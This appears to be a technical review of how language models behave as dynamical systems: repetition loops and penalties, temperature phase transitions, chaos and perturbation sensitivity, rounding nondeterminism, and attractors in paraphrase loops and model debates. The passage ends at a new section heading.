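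DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a popular repetition penalty for models that people run on their own computers, grows exponentially with the length of the matching text. To protect formatting, it restarts its count after every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Structured text is full of these characters, so matches are short and the penalty stays small. With default settings, the penalty can reach at most 4.3 if the longest stretch between these characters is six tokens, and 13.1 if it is eight. Chen and Wang found that 61% of locked passages stayed locked in the six-token case and 0.2% in the eight-token case.

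One fix is to add to DRY a term that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this reduced the number of loops that ran to the limit from 150 to 0.

Ending a loop does not ensure a good answer. Even with the improved penalty, Qwen3-4B produced only 38% of the requested items, compared with 34% with its recommended sampler. Penalties also suppress useful repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points because derivations reuse expressions. Replacing DRY's length rule with the new term avoided this loss, and only one of the 1,800 structured texts kept looping until it reached the length limit.

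### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, which gives loops more time to form. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times.

With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while the larger model that produced its training texts looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

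If the small model had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly, it would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in learning, and they demonstrate two kinds of error in their graph task.

A loop can arise when the right step is hard to recognize. Suppose that in the training data, the next step is the right path with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell the right path from four wrong ones gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. At $T=1$ the model still tries a path 70% of the time, but this falls to 10% at $T=0.2$ and 0.2% at $T=0.1$. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%.

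The other kind of error is small but persistent. When several paths were equally good, the trained model gave some of them slightly higher probability, and these tended to be the same ones each time it returned to the same point. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Its second choice was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never took the second choice, so copying from its own text cannot fully explain this consistency. Greedy decoding was 44% accurate, and adding some randomness raised accuracy to about 99%.

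Higher temperature solved the problem only where the errors were small. In a version of the hard task whose training walks also explored wrong paths, the model at $T=1$ needed an average of 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

Larger reasoning models loop less, while larger Pythia models have higher barriers to leaving a loop. These findings are compatible because the barrier determines only how hard a loop is to leave, not how often a model enters one.

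A model can also get stuck repeating a reasoning step without using the same words each time. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. It solved 61% of them at $T=0.6$, the temperature its developer recommends, but only 28% at $T=0.2$ and 22% at $T=1.0$. No response contained an exact loop. At $T=0.2$ the model kept restating the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 responses reached the token limit. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance ($p=0.09$).

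The escape law does not cover this failure. A new phrasing counts as leaving an exact loop, yet the model may still be repeating the same thought. To apply the law, one would have to define the repeated thought as a state and measure the chance of leaving it.

Circling of this kind may be an early stage of an exact loop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that large reasoning models repeat ideas before they repeat exact wording, and that the loops begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse. One response that Pipis and colleagues examined followed this order. The small model kept rederiving the same fact and then repeated one statement until the end. Its larger teacher, also using greedy decoding, made substantial progress when it continued from just before the final loop, so the loop depended on the model as well as the context.

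### Is there a phase transition?

Language models tend to repeat themselves at low sampling temperature and produce nonsense at high temperature, and these two behaviors resemble two phases of matter. In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in a system's behavior at a critical value of some parameter, strictly defined only for an infinitely large system. Sampling temperature may have such a critical value, or the text may change gradually as the temperature rises.

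Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated texts with Pythia-160M using plain sampling and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly a proper noun at one place is correlated with a proper noun some distance later:

- At $T=0.4$, the correlation leveled off at a positive value.
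- At $T=1$, it fell slowly, roughly as distance to the power $-0.2$. Human texts also show such power laws.
- At $T=1.6$, it fell much faster.

The correlation summed over all distances kept growing with text length when $T$ was below about 1, but not when it was higher. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that there is a phase transition near $T=1$. They found the same pattern in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models for five other languages. The pattern appeared only after about 100 training steps.

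Loops can produce the plateau at low temperature. Suppose half of the texts are stuck in loops without proper nouns, and the other half in loops where 30% of the words are proper nouns. Finding one proper noun then shows that the text is of the second kind, which helps predict words at any distance from that noun.

But a loop can do this without being permanent. Farid calculates that a typical Pythia-160M loop at $T=0.37$ has an even chance of lasting 1,024 cycles, or more than 20,000 tokens. The correlation measurements used texts of up to about 1,000 words, which are too short to distinguish permanent order from a loop of that length. Exact loops also can't explain the behavior just below $T=1$, because they had disappeared from Farid's samples by $T=0.9$. Looser repetition, such as a recurring topic or format, may be responsible.

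Nakaishi and colleagues also found that, at low temperature, the number of distinct periods grew with text length, which they contrast with a simple limit cycle. However, they averaged over many texts, so a single text could still follow one cycle, and one of their examples repeated every nine words or symbols. The result fits a system with very many different loops.

They also report that the model matched human text best near $T=1$. This is weak evidence that language is at a critical point, because training adjusts the model to predict human text at $T=1$.

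Power laws alone do not show that a system is critical either. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied an artificial language in which every sentence grows from a tree of fixed shape. They could calculate the next-token probabilities exactly, without training errors. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a transition.

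This happens because, in a binary tree, doubling the distance between two words typically puts their common ancestor one level higher. If each level halves the correlation, doubling the distance halves it too, which is a power law. But this language cannot get stuck in a loop, because its tree is fixed in advance, so the result weakens the argument from power laws but does not explain the plateau in Pythia.

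Other studies differ on where the change happens. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues, 2024) found changes at $T\approx0.02$ and $T\approx0.5$ for one prompt, but the values depended strongly on the prompt. The change at 0.5 also appeared in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency, so Arnold and colleagues suggest calling it a crossover, a gradual change. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) instead reports that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes share one critical temperature between meaningful text and nonsense. Repetitive and incoherent text are clearly different regimes, but it is still unclear whether a true phase transition separates them.

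### How far results on small models reach

The escape law applies to models of any size, but the measured barriers do not. Farid tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most one billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. The trend toward higher barriers comes from four models of one family, too few to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger.

Newer models often run at low temperatures without looping. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that these models' text would still become repetitive eventually, but only at lengths that users rarely reach. Another possibility, based on the escape law, is that these models rarely enter loops. Researchers can't distinguish the two explanations by observing ordinary use, but they could by starting a model inside a loop and measuring its logits.

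Loops also depend on the task. With recommended settings, Chen and Wang saw Qwen3-4B loop in none of its prose texts but in 21% of its structured ones. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 models trained to follow instructions looped in up to 95% of cases when asked for long factual lists, such as all 151 original Pokémon. Rewording the prompt and most changes to the sampler did not help. Some responses repeated a passage exactly, while others were lists whose entries gradually became the same answer. The same remedy may not work for both, since *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) found that different internal mechanisms can sustain repetition.

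## How small differences grow during generation

A repetition loop draws different openings toward the same text, which is the opposite of chaos. The trajectories of a chaotic system stay within bounds, never settle into a cycle, and have a positive Lyapunov exponent. Sensitivity to small changes does not by itself make a system chaotic. A ball balanced on a ridge may roll to either side after the slightest push, but it then comes to rest in a valley.

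### A hidden difference, then a jump

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They gave it prompts such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel, added a tiny random vector to the prompt's embeddings, and generated answers with greedy decoding. Perturbing the embeddings instead of the words let them control the size of the change.

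About 90% of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first both runs chose the same tokens, and only their hidden states differed. Sometimes this difference shrank, which made the finite-time exponent negative. Then the runs chose different tokens at some step, and the distance between them jumped and soon reached its ceiling. The separation looked smoother when Jaca and colleagues compared sentence embeddings, because each embedding averages over many tokens.

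An exponential curve generally fit these distances poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. They propose counting the tokens until the first difference instead. Their perturbations, 0.00035 or 0.0004 in length, were slightly smaller than the rounding errors of about 0.0005 that they report for the model's activations, so rounding may have affected when the runs separated.

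### Which parts of a layer stretch a difference

They computed the Jacobian of each part of a layer separately to locate the source of the sensitivity. The feed-forward block stretched its most sensitive direction in every layer, and in all but the first few layers it also stretched a typical random direction. They got similar results on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

Attention responds to a disturbance $\delta X$ of its input vectors in two ways:

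$$\delta Y=(\delta A)\,XW+A\,(\delta X)\,W.$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights and $W$ combines the value and output matrices. The first term comes from changes in the attention weights, and the second averages the disturbances using the old weights. The first term vanishes only if each token attends to only one token. The measured weights were much more spread out, so both terms contributed.

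The largest factor by which attention stretched a disturbance exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Some of this growth may come from copying. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first one and $W$ preserves lengths, a disturbance of length 1 at the first token is copied to all 100 positions. The total length across those positions is 10, although no single vector has moved by more than 1.

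Normalization divides a vector by its root mean square $S$. This removes the part of a disturbance that points along the vector and multiplies the rest by $1/S$. The rest shrinks only if $S$ is above 1, and with $S=0.5$ it would double, so Jaca and colleagues' description of normalization as the contracting part of the layer doesn't always hold. The skip connection carries the original disturbance past the block, including the part that normalization removed. Over a whole forward pass, disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, leveled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers.

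Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, had already argued that reasoning in language models is chaotic. Their "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" is a finite-time exponent across layers that tracks one chosen disturbance rather than the one that grows the most. To illustrate it, they gave a 40-layer Qwen model the input "Cats are animals", changed one coordinate of a hidden state, and checked whether each coordinate of the next layer changed by more or less than that amount. Most changed by less in early layers and by more in deep ones.

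This test can miss growth because it is applied to each coordinate separately. If each of the model's 5,120 coordinates changes by a tenth of the size of the original disturbance, they all count as converging, even though the whole vector has changed by about seven times the size of that disturbance.

Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5% of activations in every layer to zero, which lowered accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. They take this as evidence of sensitivity to initial conditions, but the intervention changes activations in all 40 layers, so it does not show that one small difference grows.

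### Is ordinary generation chaotic?

Until two runs produce different tokens, the architecture prevents the difference between them from growing exponentially with the number of tokens generated. Both runs feed back the same tokens, so they differ only in the prompt's vectors and in later vectors that depend on them. A difference passes through each layer once on its way to the vector that predicts a new token, whether that token is the tenth or the thousandth. A longer text has more paths through the layers, but these can make the difference grow no faster than a power of the text's length.

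After the first differing token, each step can add at most one position where the two texts differ. A small difference therefore cannot keep multiplying from token to token.

The same reasoning applies to the exponent that Li and colleagues define for generation but do not measure. They let the initial difference shrink to zero while keeping the number of steps fixed. Under greedy decoding, a small enough difference changes no token unless two logits are exactly equal. The two inputs therefore still differ only by the original perturbation, and the exponent is zero.

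Near ties between candidate tokens are enough to explain the observed jumps. Suppose that for one token in 20, the logit gap between the top two candidates is below 1, with these gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perturbation that shrinks every gap by 0.01 flips about one token in 2,000, and one that shrinks it by 0.001 flips one in 20,000. A perturbation ten times smaller thus takes ten times as long to produce the first difference. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per step, the same reduction would add only 23 steps. Measuring the delay for perturbations of many sizes would distinguish the two explanations.

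Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. The runs never separated with a window of one token, separated almost at once with very small windows, never separated with intermediate windows, and separated after a delay with large ones. The intermediate case shows how a perturbation's effect can disappear completely. With a window of $w$ tokens, information travels at most $w-1$ positions per layer, so in 28 layers a window of 10 reaches back 252 positions. If the two runs choose the same tokens for longer than that, the perturbed prompt can no longer affect the output. The test supports their view that attention carries the perturbation forward, but it does not show exponential growth.

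Two further findings are consistent with chaos. Plots of when a trajectory returns close to an earlier state contain many short diagonal lines, like those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, though a text that reuses phrases could also produce them. The last layer's states also seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available, but a limit cycle, which isn't chaotic, is low-dimensional too. The evidence supports sensitivity to small changes, but not chaos in the strict sense.

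A positive exponent may also come from the experiment rather than the model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly redrew each one from a model's probabilities given its neighbors. Two rings that differed in one token received the same random numbers, so any later difference had to come from that token. The exponent did depend on training, turning from negative to positive as Pythia-410M learned. But the way it varied with the number of visible neighbors was the same across 19 models. A sharp transition near $T=0.44$ was also an artifact of the set-up. At low temperature the ring filled with newline tokens, and adding one start-of-text token to the model's input largely prevented this.

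### Feeding back a vector instead of a token

Small differences can accumulate from step to step if the model feeds back a continuous vector. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied such a loop. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector $x$ and computes its next-token probabilities $p_y$. The next $x$ is the average of all token embeddings $e_y$, weighted by these probabilities:

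$$F(x)=\sum_y p_y(x)\,e_y,\qquad p(x)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\big(z(x)/T\big).$$

If "it" has probability 0.6 and "there" has 0.4, the model's next input is a soft token, the average of the two words' embeddings weighted by those probabilities. The prompt never changes and each soft token replaces the last, so the same rule acts on a state of fixed size at every step. Fixed points, attractors and Lyapunov exponents therefore have their usual meaning.

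The derivative of this map is a product of three factors:

$$DF(x)=\frac1T\,\Sigma_p\,J(x).$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the whole network, from $x$ to the final hidden state. $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, which is large when several tokens with different embeddings compete. (If a model uses separate matrices for input and output, $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance between the two kinds of embedding.)

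Temperature changes the first two factors in opposite directions. Take two tokens with embeddings $-1$ and $1$ and a logit gap of 1, so that $\Sigma_p=4p(1-p)$. Then $\Sigma_p/T$ is 0.002 at $T=0.1$, 0.84 at $T=0.5$ and 0.20 at $T=5$. It is small at low temperature because one token has nearly all the probability, which makes $\Sigma_p$ tiny, and it is small at high temperature because $\Sigma_p$ is divided by a large $T$. Jones proves that every trajectory converges to the same fixed point if the temperature is high enough. In four long temperature sweeps, he found chaos only between about $T=0.6$ and $T=1.9$, interspersed with periodic behavior.

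Without the network, a model with shared input and output embeddings would lower an energy function at every step, so it could not produce cycles or chaos.

### From repeating text to chaos

Besides temperature, Jones varied a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream in a middle layer. With some settings, Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated "is it is it" endlessly. With others, it repeated "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph or never settled. In one finely scanned region, 30% of the settings counted as chaotic because the exponent was positive and the state did not repeat within 32 steps.

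One route to chaos is period doubling, which also occurs in the logistic map. That map changes from a fixed point to a cycle of two states at $r=3$, then to cycles of four at $r\approx3.449$ and eight at $r\approx3.544$. In a wide class of systems, the intervals between doublings shrink by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692. Jones followed the "The existence" loop from period 3 through nine doublings. The last factor he could measure was 4.6688, so in this respect a map with 896 dimensions behaves much like a map of a single number.

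Large models also showed chaos. Jones varied the temperature of fourteen models without steering, and eleven had both chaotic and periodic ranges. With steering, about 21% of the settings in one scan of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic. The largest exponent was 0.64 per step, so small differences nearly doubled at each step in that setting. Qwen2.5-72B was chaotic only in a narrow band.

These labels come from finite runs. When Jones extended 192 randomly chosen runs labeled chaotic from the finely scanned region to 100,000 steps, 49 ended in cycles, so at least some of the apparent chaos was a long transient.

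Jones proved that three periodic orbits exist and attract nearby states, but he has no such proof of chaos. He used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, so rounding cannot invalidate the result. The calculation covers all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so these are attractors in the strict sense in a complete trained transformer. One orbit has period 8. The other two, with periods 2 and 3, coexist at another setting, so the starting state can determine which text the loop repeats forever. The proofs cover only tiny neighborhoods around the orbits. For the orbit of period 2, the radius is $2^{-681}$, or about $10^{-205}$.

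Chaotic dynamics can produce text that looks periodic. In 65 of 182 chaotic runs along one line of settings, the most likely token followed an exactly repeating pattern for 2,000 steps while the probabilities kept changing.

These results do not show that ordinary generation is chaotic. It feeds back a discrete token, which erases any difference too small to change which token is chosen, and its context grows with each token. As $T$ approaches zero, Jones's map approaches greedy decoding with a memory of one token. But the short memory does not explain the chaos. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four in five of the tested temperatures when given its last 8 or 16 soft tokens, compared with one in three when given only the last one.

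The map most resembles Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that also feeds back averaged embeddings, although its published version averages only the most likely tokens and lets the context grow. Other latent-reasoning methods feed back hidden states, which are also continuous, but they don't average over tokens, so the formula for $DF$ would change. Models that apply one block repeatedly resemble the map less. Jones found convergence and an oscillating instability in one such model, Huginn, but no chaos.

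### Rounding errors as perturbations

Perturbations also arise without an experimenter, because computers round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, $(100+0.4)+0.4$ gives 100, while $100+(0.4+0.4)$ gives 101. The order of additions inside a model can thus change its logits slightly. This can change the chosen token when the top probabilities are close, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

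He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) traced the problem to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The batch size varies with the server's load and affects the order of additions. According to the passage Simon Willison quotes on his blog, this is the main reason nearly all language model services give varying results, and it affects CPUs as well as GPUs.

The number format strongly affects how soon texts separate. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can easily decide a close choice. In the 32-bit format, they are about 0.000002 apart. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues tested bfloat16 with greedy decoding on 12 hardware and batch configurations. Reasoning models produced different texts on essentially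 every problem, usually within the first 100 tokens or so. Software written by He's team fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size. This removes the variation within one device, but it slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and results can still differ between types of GPU.

Jones tested whether a change in batching affects chaotic loops more than periodic ones. He ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of Qwen2.5-0.5B twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. Within the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the most likely tokens of the two runs differed in 173 chaotic loops and 7 periodic ones. When he kept the grouping fixed, both runs of each loop were identical to the last bit.

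The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their exponents. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, a difference of $10^{-16}$ takes about 107 steps to reach 0.01. Near an attracting cycle, the loop shrinks rounding errors as they arise. But with the lower precision of bfloat16, nearly all loops, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

### Different words and different answers

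How much early errors compound depends on whether the model can correct them. If each token has a 0.01% chance of introducing an error that the model can never undo, 90% of 1,000-token texts are free of such errors, but only 37% of 10,000-token texts are. If the model instead has a 1% chance per token of correcting an existing error, the share of time it spends in error levels off at about 1%, however long the text.

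A changed token stays in the context, and the difference persisted in all 96 trials that Vera Zúñiga ran with ordinary generation in three Pythia models. But later text can correct a wrong step in an argument, although not every model does this successfully. In one case, a small reasoning model got stuck at a point from which its larger teacher made progress.

Jones measured how often a change of batch layout altered the final answer to 256 grade-school mathematics problems, using 16-bit arithmetic:

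| Model | Tokens fed back | Soft tokens fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.2% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5% | 28.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.9% | 19.5% |

(The first model decoded greedily when it fed back tokens, and the other three sampled.)

The contrast in the first row does not isolate the effect of soft tokens. Qwen2.5-7B solved 89% of the problems with ordinary reasoning but at most 30% with Soft Thinking. When Jones kept the Soft Thinking procedure but fed back only the most likely token, 17.6% of answers still changed, which is not clearly different from 21%.

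In the three reasoning models, 290 of the 293 changed answers were on problems where at least one run reached its limit of 1,536 thinking steps or 256 answer tokens. A small difference in wording can decide whether a run finishes within the limit. On problems that both runs finished, only 3 of 480 answers changed with soft tokens, and none of 477 changed with sampled tokens. These problems were probably easier. Even with 4,096 thinking steps, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed 8.6% of its answers with soft tokens and 17.2% with sampled tokens.

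Yuan and colleagues also found that results varied less than wording. Nearly all texts diverged, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest varied by at most 9% between configurations. The share of individual answers that changed may be higher, because newly wrong and newly correct answers cancel out in the average.

Feedback carries rounding errors forward. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was given 128 two-digit additions with a short version of Soft Thinking, changing the batch layout altered 47% of its answers. The share fell to 0.8% when Jones reset the model's internal state to that of a reference run before every step, so that no error could carry over. But the procedure was also unreliable at this kind of task. In an earlier test, the same model got only 23 of 96 additions right. At a temperature where it got 90 right, changing the batch layout altered no answers.

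Li and colleagues suggest that hallucinations arise when chaos amplifies small deviations. Jones tested a related idea on 4,000 multiplication problems. Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary sampled answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts where its soft-token loop was chaotic. The gap disappeared once he accounted for problem difficulty. The model's uncertainty about its first token also explained nearly all of the gap.

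## Where repeated rewriting and model-to-model conversations settle

Exact loops form token by token within a single text. Software can also loop whole messages by feeding a model's answer back to the same model, or to another one, without a person in between. Everything after the opening text then comes from the models and the sampler, so these loops test the dynamical view more cleanly than an ordinary chat does.

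A rewriting loop can return to an earlier state if it passes on only the latest version. But the transcript of a conversation keeps growing, so only a projection of it can settle.

### Paraphrasing in circles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each round paraphrasing the output of the last. They also ran four of the models on 400 Chinese sentences. The text tended to alternate between two versions, even though most sentences have a great many paraphrases. In one run about the US Senate filibuster, GPT-4o-mini called it a "safeguard" in round 7 and a "protection" in round 8, then repeated the round 7 version in round 9 with one word added.

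This can be measured with the edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. The periodicity $\tau$ is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds before it. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high $\tau$ is evidence of a cycle only if successive paraphrases keep changing, which they did. With a prompt that demanded more variety, texts two rounds apart had an average edit distance of 0.33, compared with 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

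The models also assigned higher probabilities to their next version as the rewriting continued. For GPT-4o-mini, perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) fell to about 1.19, or about 84% per token. Wang and colleagues also computed how likely a model was to produce the previous version from the new one. This was less likely than the forward rewrite at first, but about as likely after several rounds.

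This suggests why the period is two. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The instruction to paraphrase rules out returning A unchanged, so two is the shortest cycle it allows. When the prompt also contained the previous version and asked for a text different from both, the period rose to three, which supports this explanation.

Other reversible tasks gave similar scores, including 0.86 for polishing a paragraph and 0.87 for translating it back and forth. (Translation returns to the original language every second round by construction, so only the similarity of the wording is informative.)

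Wang and colleagues tried hard to break the cycle. Choosing one of four prompts at random in each round didn't do it, and neither did alternating among four models. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the alternation survived until the text turned into nonsense. Other changes weakened it:

| Change | $\tau$ before | $\tau$ after |
|---|---|---|
| prompt demanding more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
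| replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| inserting or deleting words at random, 5% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| swapping words, 5% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The edits come closest here to testing for a basin of attraction, but they lower $\tau$ by themselves, because two rounds of edits lie between the versions $\tau$ compares. A better test would disturb the text once, let the model continue, and check whether the text returned to the same two versions. Even if the cycle is an attractor, the text might not return to it. Every starting sentence has its own pair of versions, so there are very many cycles, and a small edit could move the text into the basin of a neighboring one.

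The default procedure also favors cycles. In each round the software generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which made each step nearly deterministic. Picking a candidate at random, which is closer to ordinary use, reduced the periodicity. Picking the least predictable candidate reduced it further but changed the meaning more. An ordinary chain of single samples would therefore cycle less strongly than the chains measured under the default procedure.

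### How the instruction shapes the outcome

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) compared paraphrasing, which preserves meaning, with a task that does not. He ran two 50-step loops with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model at $T=0.8$, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people across cultures. In one loop, he prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. In the other, he prompted it to summarize the text and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

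Tacheny compared versions of the text by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, rescaled to match human judgments. In the fluency loop, each version scored 0.82 to 0.95 against the one before it, and similarity to the original leveled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, successive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. He calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory.

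He also searched for attractors, which he defines as the centers of stretches where the text stays within a chosen radius of similarity. The fluency loop had five at the smallest radius, two at the next and one at the largest. A text that drifted slowly in one direction would show the same pattern, so the count is weak evidence of where the loop would settle.

He observed no oscillation, but his method was unlikely to detect a rapid one. It counts a stretch only if successive versions are similar, allowing at most two dissimilar steps in a row. A loop that alternated between two very different statements would fail this test at every step and be classified as exploratory. In the fluency loop, two wordings with the same meaning have nearly the same embedding, so a cycle like the one Wang and colleagues found would look like a single stable state.

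The comparison shows that the same model at the same temperature can settle or keep moving depending on its instruction. This is unsurprising when one instruction is to keep the meaning and the other is to reverse it, and the evidence is one run with each instruction, both starting from the same sentence. Still, the prompt is part of the rule that the loop repeats, so what someone calls "the attractor" of a model can depend on the prompt.

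### Debates between two models

Conversations have no such fixed task and can involve two different models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. One participant received an argument in favor and the other an argument against. The participants were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play).

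Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that what remained reflected the model more than the subject. They call the last message of a debate its endpoint. If each model has its own attractor, its self-play endpoints should lie close together and far from those of other models. Their separation score for model $A$ is

$$S(A)=\frac{\min_{B\neq A} D(A,B)}{W(A)},$$

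where $D(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and an endpoint of $B$, and $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of $A$'s endpoints from their own center $\mu_A$. The score exceeded 1 for every model, ranging from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping conclude that each model has a separate region.

The score cannot support this conclusion, because it exceeds 1 for any data with some spread. The average squared distance between two sets of points is

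$$D(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2,$$

so $S(A)$ equals 1 plus something positive. Two models with exactly the same distribution of endpoints would both score 2 against each other.

Their data do support a weaker claim, that the models' endpoints differ but overlap a great deal. Nemotron's low score comes from comparison with Gemini Flash. The published figures imply a squared distance of 0.115 between the centers of these two models' endpoints, while chance would typically produce only about 0.02 with one endpoint per topic. Ko and Geiping also ran a permutation test on a two-dimensional projection, shuffling the labels 1,000 times. Grouping endpoints by model gave a silhouette score (a measure of how well groups separate, from $-1$ to 1) of only 0.07, but this was higher than chance would explain. Grouping by topic gave $-0.03$.

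In mixed play, Ko and Geiping first asked whether partners become more alike. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the self-play endpoints on a topic, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the endpoints when the two models debate each other. The contraction is

$$C=1-\frac{\|m_A-m_B\|}{\|s_A-s_B\|}.$$

A value of 0.25 means the models ended 25% closer together than in self-play. The average over 17 pairs was 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest value (68.0%), while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart than in self-play ($-1.3\%$).

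Some contraction would occur even if neither model changed its style, because the two mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation, while the self-play endpoints come from different ones. If a debate about zoos has turned to breeding programs, both final messages will be about breeding programs. Contraction also does not imply agreement, since Grok's messages could move close to its partner's in the embedding while the two models still held different positions.

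To see who moved, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model went along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's:

$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\|s_B-s_A\|^2}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model made no progress toward its partner's endpoint, and at $\alpha=1$ it covered the full distance. If the endpoints are 10 units apart and the model moves 3 units along the line between them and 8 units sideways, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the sideways drift is 0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull toward its partners, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67. Ko and Geiping describe Claude Haiku 4.5 as a strong attractor and GPT-4.1 nano as malleable. But GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 pairs, so its score may depend on that partner.

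This measure has a bias that Ko and Geiping do not correct. Suppose the partner has no influence, so $m_A$ is the endpoint of another self-play run. The displacement $m_A-s_A$ and the line $s_B-s_A$ both start at $s_A$, so random variation in $s_A$ shifts both in the same way and makes $\alpha$ positive on average. For two identical models, $\alpha$ would be about 0.5. If the squared distance between the models' typical endpoints is twice the variance from run to run, $\alpha$ would be about 0.25, close to Claude Haiku's score. Calculating $\alpha$ with a second self-play run in place of the debate, and subtracting the result, would correct the bias. Ko and Geiping made this kind of correction for sideways drift, where the baseline of 0.75 accounts for most of the measured 0.82.

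The bias makes models with variable endpoints look malleable. GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron, the two with the strongest pull, also had the widest spread of the seven models in mixed play. Claude Haiku's result is harder to explain this way because its spread was average.

Independent evidence also points to Claude Haiku's influence. A separate model rated every message for traits such as flattery and rebuttal. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next-highest model scored 0.12. Claude Haiku's partners also made more of these comments than they did in self-play. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite made their partners more flattering. These comparisons do not use $\alpha$, so they are better evidence that one model can change another's behavior.

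### What the word "attractor" requires

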